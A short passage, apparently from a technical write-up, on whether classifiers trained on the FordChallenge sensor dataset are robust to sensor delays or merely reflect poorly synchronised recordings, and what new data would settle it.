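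FordChallenge could be an example of either alternative. Its classifiers weren't trained on delays, but they averaged 86.5% accuracy with or without one. The label may depend mostly on individual sensors or slow trends, or an offset in the recordings may have hidden a useful relationship between sensors. Correcting the published data can't settle the question, because the data has already been cut into windows. Settling it would take new recordings with synchronised sensors and a classifier trained on them. If the new classifier were more accurate than the original ones and lost accuracy when one sensor was delayed, the original result would have reflected poor training data rather than robustness.
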